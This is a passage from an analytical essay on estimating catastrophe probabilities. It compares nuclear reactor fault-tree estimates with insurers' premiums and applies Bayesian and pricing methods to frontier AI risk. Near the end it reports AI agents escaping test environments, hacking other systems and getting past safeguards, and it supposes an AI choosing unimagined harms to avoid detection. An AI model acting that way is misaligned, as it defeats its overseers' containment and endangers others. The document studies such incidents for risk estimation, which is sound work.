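The engineers' 1 in 20,000 and the insurers' 1 in 400 differ by a factor of 50. Chernick and colleagues settled on about 1 in 400 as a rough summary for the commercial pool's policies, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200, so the factor could be anywhere from 27 to 100.

They thought the Reactor Safety Study might be wrong, or the insurers might have had different information. Either would mean a real disagreement about risk. But they also allowed that the two figures might describe different events, or that their own formula might be missing a component.

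The most likely missing component is a risk load. If a premium is 0.1% of the policy limit, simple division gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a risk multiple of 3 lowers that to about 1 in 3,000. Chernick and colleagues' estimate of 1 in 400 needs a smaller correction because they had already deducted 30% for expenses, equivalent to a multiple of about 1.4. Raising the multiple to 3 divides their probability by 2.1, giving 1 in 840. A multiple of 5, near the top of the usual range for catastrophe bonds, divides it by 3.5, giving 1 in 1,400.

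Insurers also pay for accidents that don't melt the core, and the Reactor Safety Study estimated some of these separately. For pressurized water reactors, it gave 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year for accidents in which the core didn't melt and the containment held, and 1 in 25,000 for those in which only the containment failed. For boiling water reactors, it gave 1 in 10,000 for accidents without a melt. Adding these to the core melts, with two pressurized reactors for each boiling one, gives about 1 in 2,700, or 7.5 times the rate for core melts alone.

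The true correction is probably smaller than 7.5, because many of these accidents would cost far less than the $300 million property limit. For liability policies, the difference in events widens the gap, since by the study's estimates most core melts would do little harm to the public. Chernick and colleagues calculated that even if every melt cost insurers the full $160 million, the study's figures would justify a premium of only about $12,700 a year. The average premium was $380,000, thirty times as much.

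Another part of the gap arises because the study's 1 in 20,000 was a median, while an insurer's expected loss depends on the mean. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 5, the range the study reported, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the range should have been wider, as the reviewers thought, the mean would be higher. With an error factor of 20, it would be about five times the median.

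The table combines these corrections under three sets of assumptions. The factors in each column multiply to about 50.

| Part of the gap | Small corrections | Middle | Large corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk load (multiples of 2, 3 and 5) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Different events | 1 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Median instead of mean | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Real disagreement | 22 | 5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 3 used to adjust for different events is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Under the middle assumptions, the engineers' and insurers' estimates differed by a factor of about 5, which is no more than the uncertainty the study reported. In the earlier comparison, for accidents costing $25 million, they still differed by a factor of about 10 after corrections for refunds and risk load. A factor of 5 to 10 therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the real disagreement. Some of it may be due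 to hindsight, since the 1981 premiums were set after Three Mile Island.

### Which biases shrink with experience

Experience is most useful for correcting the probabilities of paths that analysts have already included. According to the NRC's history of risk assessment, the Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of core melts. Both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, so analysts could learn from it by revising probabilities already in their trees. More years of operation also improve estimates of component failures and, more slowly, of common-cause failures.

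Omissions are harder to correct because analysts often discover them only after something has gone wrong. In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because of events the analysts hadn't considered. If a fault tree gives 1 in a million and the omitted events add 1 in 100,000, the true risk is eleven times the estimate. Making every modeled accident ten times less likely would cut the estimate by 90% but the true risk by only 8%.

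Some biases in prices can shrink too. An insurer that becomes more confident in its estimates should need a smaller risk load. Trout reports that the US nuclear pool has steadily passed less of its risk to reinsurers, although it still has few claims to learn from. But its maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, has hardly grown since 1957, so decades of experience have revealed almost nothing new about how insurers would price the largest accidents.

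Conflicts of interest persist over time, although better data leave less room for judgment. Disagreement over which events to count also persists, but analysts can avoid much of it by agreeing on a definition before they see the results. An insurance policy against extinction can't pay out, and more experience won't change that.

### Errors that both methods share

Agreement between a fault tree and a price is weak evidence that either is right if the insurer relied on the engineers. Suppose engineers overlook a path to disaster and estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. An insurer reads their report and charges five times the expected loss. An analyst who infers the probability from the premium, using a risk multiple of 5, will get 1 in 10,000 again. The price then seems to confirm the fault tree even though both omit the same path.

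Nuclear insurers' prices in the 1970s implied a much higher risk than the Reactor Safety Study estimated, so the insurers evidently didn't copy the study. Investors in catastrophe bonds usually start from the modelers' estimate, and insurers of frontier AI would probably depend on engineers too. If Trout's proposed mutual borrowed its experts from the companies it insured, its prices would be a poor check on those companies' own risk models.

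An error in the NRC analysts' event trees would also affect their counts of near misses. Taylor acknowledged that, until shortly before his 1992 report, the analysts hadn't evaluated accidents that began while a reactor was shut down.

Shared evidence can also push two estimates too high. The NRC's first study of near misses agreed well with the insurers' 1 in 400, but both figures came after Three Mile Island, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

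Carpenter and colleagues provide a formula for what an analyst misses by relying only on past events. For a kind of catastrophe that people have imagined but never seen, the average shortfall in expected annual loss is

shortfall = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here π is the chance that the analyst takes the catastrophe into account, λ is its expected number of occurrences a year, and ξ is its average cost. If a catastrophe is expected once every 50 years and costs $20 billion on average, its expected loss is $400 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of considering it would underestimate the total by $300 million a year on average.

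Writing scenarios reduces this shortfall, but underwriters can't check their estimate for each scenario until a catastrophe happens. A hazard that nobody has imagined will also be missing from the scenarios, and therefore from both fault trees and insurance prices. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who write scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the dangers they haven't thought of. The side effects of COVID-19 lockdowns surprised governments and businesses as well as insurers, according to Trout, so consulting more institutions wouldn't necessarily have helped.

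### Where AI differs most from reactors

The risk from frontier AI may change much faster than the risk from reactors did. If it doubles every year, a clean record from this year counts as one year of evidence about today's risk, last year's counts as half a year, and the year before that as a quarter. However far back the record goes, the total never exceeds two years. Five developers with such a record would therefore provide the equivalent of at most ten developer-years, which by the 5% standard used for reactors would rule out only rates above about 0.3 catastrophes a year per developer. The 4,500 clean reactor-years since Three Mile Island rule out rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, as long as the rate has stayed roughly constant.

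If the risk from AI is falling because safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, the old record is too pessimistic instead. For reactors, analysts could point to particular repairs and argue that the rate had fallen, but with AI they may not know which way to adjust the record.

AI also has only a handful of developers, and they could share the same weakness because they use similar training methods. Clean records from five developers may therefore provide little more evidence than a clean record from one. The US, by contrast, has about 95 operating reactors, and a fault at one usually leaves the others running.

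Having so few customers also makes competition between insurers unlikely. Trout expects his proposed insurance requirement to produce a single insurer, either a developer-owned mutual or an association of insurance companies. He sees this as an advantage, because a monopoly would have more reason to pay for safety research. But it would make the price harder to interpret. An association without competitors might charge too much, while a mutual might charge too little to please its owners. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial-strength rating, partly so that it could resist pressure from the AI industry to underprice the risk.

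The worst outcomes have no usable market price. Insurers in 1973 wouldn't cover a $10 billion reactor accident, but someone could have sold that cover, because courts and claimants would have survived. Extinction would leave no courts or claimants, and people who had permanently lost control to AI systems might not be able to enforce a contract. Estimates for those outcomes have to come from scenario models and forecasters' judgment. If a model omits an important path to extinction, there is no price or record of past cases that would reveal the mistake.

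## Combining engineering and market estimates for AI

Analysts can allow for the chance that a risk model has left something out, even if they can't tell what. To do so, they need a second estimate from outside the model, which might come from an insurer's price or a forecasting panel. They can also update an estimate with experience, average it with another, or correct it using smaller accidents. Each method requires judgments beyond its formula, and some of those judgments have already caused problems in nuclear safety.

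### Allowing for a wrong model

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a fault tree puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the tree is unsound. If it is unsound, the best remaining estimate is 1% a year, taken from an insurer's price. The combined estimate is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000 a year, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the tree is unsound.

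The correction matters most when the calculated probability is very small. If the tree had given 1%, the same as the outside estimate, accounting for the chance of error would not have changed the result.

Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be unsound by dividing it into a background theory, a model that applies the theory, and a calculation. If these have a 99%, 97% and 99% chance, respectively, of being good enough, the whole argument has a 95% chance of being sound. They look to other fields for realistic error rates. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. For frontier AI, the model is the weakest of the three parts, and 97% looks generous because nobody has been able to test a model of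 an AI catastrophe against a real one.

The outside estimate is even harder to make, and the result depends heavily on it. Replacing the example's 1% with 0.1% gives 1.5 in 10,000, while replacing it with 10% gives 51 in 10,000.

An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. They reasoned partly that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument. If such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion.

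A second argument reduces the problem if it is likely to hold when the first fails. Two independent arguments that each have a 5% chance of being unsound would both fail 1 time in 400, which lowers the estimate in the example from 6 to about 1.2 in 10,000. But arguments, like generators, can have common-cause failures. Two fault trees by analysts who consulted the same experts provide much less protection than two independent arguments.

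The formula would have worked fairly well for reactors. With a 10% chance that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was unsound, and the insurers' 1 in 400 as the outside estimate, the formula gives about 1 in 3,400 per reactor-year. That is closer than either estimate to the US record of one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. But 10% is easy to choose with hindsight, and 50% would have given 1 in 780.

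### Updating with experience

Another approach is to start from a model or a price and let the record adjust it. The usual tool is the gamma distribution, which describes an uncertain rate with two numbers, a shape a and an exposure b. Its mean is a/b, as if someone had already seen a events in b units of exposure. After n real events in an exposure T, the new mean is

(a + n) / (b + T)

If a fault tree gives an estimate of 1 catastrophe in 1,000 developer-years, an analyst can represent it with a gamma distribution that has a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 500 developer-years. After 20 developer-years without a catastrophe, the mean is 0.5/520, or 0.96 in 1,000, which is almost unchanged. If one catastrophe has occurred in that time, the mean is 1.5/520, or 2.9 in 1,000, about three times the original estimate.

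The exposure b measures how much the analyst trusts the starting estimate. A shape of 0.05 and an exposure of 50 give the same mean of 1 in 1,000, but one catastrophe would raise the mean to 15 in 1,000. No formula can determine b, and for AI there is little to base it on.

Nuclear engineers were arguing about such choices in the late 1970s. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) started from 310 US reactor-years without a core melt and counted the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a core melt. They combined this record with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, which they treated as the opinion of an expert who had probably put the rate ten times too low. The most likely rate was 1.8 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, close to the study's figure. In February 1979, a month before the Three Mile Island accident, Rasmussen cited the analysis to a congressional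 subcommittee.

Robert Easterling, of Sandia National Laboratories, doubted that 310 reactor-years without a core melt could almost cancel a tenfold correction. In *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980), he traced the result to the starting distribution, which had a shape of only 0.12. A gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b peaks at (a − 1)/b, so when finding the most likely melt rate, a shape of 0.12 acts like a record of minus 0.88 core melts. That negative count nearly cancelled the one melt in 6,667 reactor-years that represented the corrected study.

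Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded in *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980) that they had given too much weight to very small rates. The mistake affected the mean much less than the most likely rate. Their critics' version raised the most likely rate eightfold, but the mean only from 1.7 to 2.9 in 10,000. The AI example above has the same weakness, because its shape parameter is also below 1. After one catastrophe in 20 developer-years, its mean is 2.9 in 1,000 but its peak is still about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate based on the peak would seem to ignore the catastrophe.

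The two disputed means, 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 3,400 per reactor-year, now look good because they fall on either side of the actual 1 in 5,000. Most of their accuracy came from the judgment that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was too low. The record of 310 reactor-years without a core melt contributed almost nothing. When Harry Martz, of Los Alamos, fitted a gamma distribution to the study's own results in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979), adding that record lowered the mean only from 8.0 to 7.8 in 100,000.

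A wider starting distribution can move much further. Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, also started from the Reactor Safety Study. In his calculation, which he meant only to illustrate the procedure, a record without a core melt cut the mean by a factor of two to four. For a rare disaster, the decision whether to count one event can affect the estimate more than the mathematics does. Lewis's paper appeared five years after Three Mile Island, and counting that accident as a melt would have raised his estimate.

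The formula also assumes a constant rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used gamma distributions taken from earlier risk assessments and counted Fukushima as one accident. With every reactor-year weighted equally, Fukushima raised the estimated worldwide rate by about 8%. They then let the rate drift, so that each year's evidence lost about a fifth of its weight annually, and the same accident raised the estimate 44-fold. (Their abstract gives a factor of ten.)

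AI evidence should probably lose weight faster than that. Suppose there are five developers, and all earlier evidence, including the starting estimate, loses half its weight every year. If three years passed without a catastrophe and one occurred in the fourth, the mean would rise from 0.1% to 2.5% per developer-year. If the evidence kept its full weight, the same 20 developer-years would raise the mean to only 0.29%.

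An analyst can also use the record to reject an estimate. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) tested the core damage frequencies claimed for new reactors planned or built in India, which were 1 to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. Commercial reactors worldwide had suffered six to eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, depending on how one counts Fukushima. Raju calculated that a true rate of 1 in 10 million or less was all but impossible, even allowing for steady safety improvements.

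This is strong evidence against claims of such a rate for reactors in general, but weaker evidence against the same claim for a particular new design. AI developers could defend every new model in the same way.

### Averaging the two estimates

If a risk model gives 0.1% a year and a price implies 1.5%, the simplest compromise is an average. Because the two figures differ by a large factor, analysts often use the geometric mean:

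combined estimate = √(0.001 × 0.015) = 0.0039, or about 0.4%

The ordinary mean of the two estimates is 0.8%. It is the right choice if one of the sources is correct and the analyst has no idea which. The model-error formula gives the same result with a 50% chance that the model is unsound. The geometric mean suits two rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An analyst who trusts the model more can give it more weight. With two-thirds of the weight on the model, the weighted geometric mean is 0.25%.

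For reactors, the geometric mean of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 400 is about 1 in 2,800, while the ordinary mean is 1 in 780. The geometric mean is much closer to the record, but one core melt is too little evidence to show which average is better in general.

Averaging is a mistake if one source has copied another. Suppose forecasters say 1.5%, engineers say 0.1%, and an insurer that has read the engineers' report also says 0.1%. The geometric mean is 0.25%. Counting the engineers and the insurer as one source raises it to 0.4%.

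It is also a mistake to rely on averaging to reduce a bias that the analyst could have corrected. If the 1.5% comes from dividing a premium of 6% of the policy limit by a risk multiple of 4, then the geometric mean of the raw 6% and the model's 0.1% is 0.8%, twice the 0.4% that the corrected figure gives. If either estimate is zero, as the price of a bet on extinction should be, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other estimate is.

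Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the two estimates. Suppose engineers and insurers both start from 1 in 1,000, and each group notices a different warning sign that is ten times as common before a catastrophe as at other times. Each group will report about 1%, so any average of their estimates will also be about 1%. If the two signs are independent, someone who knew of both should estimate 9%.

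### Correcting both methods with smaller losses

Neither a fault tree nor a price has to wait for a catastrophe to be tested. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters against what has happened. The simplest correction is

corrected estimate = model's estimate × lesser events observed / lesser events predicted

If a model predicts two AI-related losses above $1 million per developer-year and six occur, its estimated probability of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

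Policies with low limits can provide a similar check on prices, because insurers do pay claims on them. If insurers collect $50 million in premiums for small AI policies and pay out $20 million, the risk multiple is 2.5. An analyst can then divide the premium for a much larger policy by 2.5 to estimate its expected claims.

Both corrections assume that a ratio measured on small losses also holds for large ones. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* used accident data in which losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as reactor risk studies had estimated. The gap grew with the size of the loss, so a correction based on small accidents would have been far too small. Market prices probably produce the opposite error. Insurers usually charge a larger risk load for rare, enormous losses, so a multiple taken from small policies would make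 a catastrophe look too likely. The true rate may therefore lie between the two corrected figures.

Precursors are better evidence than small losses because they lie on the path to the catastrophe. Johnson and Rasmuson developed a Bayesian version of the NRC's near-miss calculation in a 1996 paper listed in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021).

Events of this kind may already have happened with AI. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. These agents got past at least one safeguard, and a large AI-caused cyberattack could well begin the same way.

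To turn such cases into a rate, analysts would need to estimate each one's chance of becoming a catastrophe. Suppose there are three escapes in ten developer-years, with chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The rate is 0.012/10, or 1.2 in 1,000 per developer-year. If a second team estimates the third escape's chance at 1 in 1,000 as well, the rate falls to 0.3 in 1,000. To settle such a disagreement, analysts would need developers to report much more about each escape than that it happened.

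| What developers would report | What analysts would use it for |
|---|---|
| Every escape that meets a fixed definition, however harmless | Avoiding a count of only the most newsworthy cases |
| The number and length of comparable runs without an escape | Calculating a rate |
| The agent's tools and permissions, and whether testers had told it to attack | Judging whether the same thing could happen in ordinary use |
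| Which safeguards failed, which held and which the agent never reached | Estimating the chance of a worse outcome |
| Who or what stopped the agent, and how long that took | Separating good design from luck |
| What the developer changed afterward | Deciding whether the case still applies |

Definitions would need particular care. In *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* (1979), Apostolakis and Mosleh describe a dispute over how often reactors' emergency shutdown systems had failed. The NRC counted one failure in 7,908 trials. EPRI, the industry's research institute, offered several interpretations of the same experience, including no failures in 114,332 tests. AI developers could similarly disagree about what counts as a test run or an escape.

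Jackson and colleagues note that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, so even a complete set of reports might miss some escapes. Test environments also differ from ordinary use because testers may deliberately provoke dangerous behavior. For now, the 2026 cases are most useful for estimating the early steps of a fault tree, such as how often a particular kind of containment fails. There is still no record of the later steps, from an escaped agent to enormous damage.

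### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

None of these methods helps with a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues designed "dark speculation" so that fewer catastrophes go unimagined. One group would write scenarios and separate underwriters would price them. The writers would belong to an agency, which could be a company, a charity or part of a government. After each scenario, the agency would combine the underwriters' estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on the next scenario.

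Their mathematical model treats the effects of each kind of risk up to time t as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is a steady trend and σw(t) is ordinary random fluctuation. Each Z is the loss from one sudden catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes so far, which arrive at an average rate λ. Dark speculation deliberately ignores the first two terms. For catastrophes that have happened, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the years observed, and the estimated cost ξ is their average loss. For imagined ones, the underwriters supply both. The estimate of total expected loss per year is then

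λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

with a further term for each additional kind of catastrophe. If two past attacks in ten years cost $1 billion each, the first term is $200 million a year. If underwriters expect an imagined attack on a power grid once in 200 years at a cost of $60 billion, the second is $300 million, for a total of $500 million.

This addition works only if the scenarios don't overlap. A grid attack that also shuts down hospitals could easily be counted in two of them. The underwriters also have to estimate how often a class of similar events occurs, because any one detailed scenario has practically no chance of happening exactly as written.

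Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart mainly to prevent exaggeration. People who have just written a vivid story about the end of a city may find it too believable, and one inflated estimate could persuade a regulator to ban a technology. The underwriters can look at the story more skeptically. If the writers would have estimated a 1 in 20 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster and the underwriters estimate 1 in 2,000, the expected annual loss falls from $5 billion to $50 million.

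The argument is sensible, but the model doesn't prove it, because it assumes that underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, since larger disasters are rarer and leave less evidence. Ord and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which a "blue" team makes an objective assessment, a "red" team tries to show that there is a danger, and the two repeatedly criticize each other's work. This gives both teams more chances to find mistakes, but also to persuade each other of the same mistake.

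Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. Scenario writers may keep returning to familiar dangers. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to avoid detection might choose a kind of harm that nobody had written about. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce these risks but make it harder for experts to share and check the scenarios. Underwriters also cannot compare an imagined loss with a real one, and although the model allows for errors in estimated costs, it assumes that they average out to zero.

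The US Treasury's annual terrorism exercise already does half of this by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed scenario. For the Atlanta scenario, the Treasury specified the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium and the wind speed, then asked for property, business-interruption and workers' compensation losses. An AI version could describe a flaw in one widely used model and ask insurers how many of their policyholders it would affect, which would help with the problem of correlated claims. To get a probability, the Treasury would also have to ask how often insurers expected an event at least that costly, but insurers would lose no money if their answers were inaccurate.

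### A mutual insurer owned by AI developers

Trout proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, that would both model the risk and set the price. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves instead.

Trout argues that mutuals are good at judging and reducing their members' risks. Members have less reason to hide problems from a company they own, and they put pressure on careless members whose accidents they would have to pay for. He finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. If the mutual had no competitors, no rival could use its safety research to undercut it. Its staff could inspect each developer and adjust that developer's premium, like the engineers behind the nuclear pool's Engineering Rating Factor.

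He also argues that this could fail if courts judge developers by the industry's normal practice. A monopoly insurer may then prefer to keep standards low, since higher standards would expose more of its members to lawsuits. He therefore favors strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

A mutual's premium would mostly reflect its risk model, but outside reinsurers could supply a more independent price. Suppose the mutual's model gives a 0.1% annual chance of a full claim, and reinsurers charge 2% of the limit. With a risk multiple of 4, their price implies a 0.5% chance, five times the mutual's figure. A gap that large would be a good reason to reexamine the mutual's model, provided the reinsurers hadn't just added a large margin to the mutual's numbers.

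### One AI catastrophe from model and price to a range

The following example applies these steps to a single top event: in a given year, one developer's AI system carries out or enables a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage to other people and companies. Every input is invented, including the premium and the clean record.

| Step | Illustrative inputs | Chance per developer-year |
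|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 2 serious attempts a year; 1% get past all safeguards; 5% of those do $500 million of damage | 0.1% |
| Price of a $500 million policy | Premium of 6% of the limit; risk multiple of 4; every claim uses the full limit | 1.5% |
| Price, adjusted to the same top event | Half of claims come from cyberattacks; courts hold the developer liable for half of such attacks | 1.5% |
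| Model-error formula | 20% chance that the model is unsound; adjusted price as the outside estimate | 0.38% |
| Geometric mean | Equal weights | 0.39% |
| Update of a 0.4% estimate | Gamma shape of 0.5, exposure of 125; 20 developer-years without such an attack | 0.34% |

The adjustment in the third row leaves the price unchanged only because its two parts cancel. The policy also covers other catastrophes, which halves the figure, but it pays for only half of the cyberattacks, which doubles it.

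The close agreement between the model-error formula and the geometric mean is also a coincidence. If the risk multiple were 2, the price would imply 3%, and the two methods would give 0.68% and 0.55%. The last row depends on there having been no such attacks in those 20 developer-years. If there had been one, the updated figure would be 1.0%.

The inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the model's estimate has an error factor of 10 (a factor of ten either way) and the price has an error factor of 4. If their errors are independent, the error factor of the geometric mean is

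exp(½ × √((ln 10)² + (ln 4)²)) = 3.8

This gives a range of 0.10% to 1.5% per developer-year, or 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 70. If the same mistakes affect both estimates, the errors no longer partly cancel, so the error factor rises to √(10 × 4), or 6.3, and the range widens to between 0.06% and 2.5%. The wider range is safer to use if the underwriters set their price after reading the developer's risk model.
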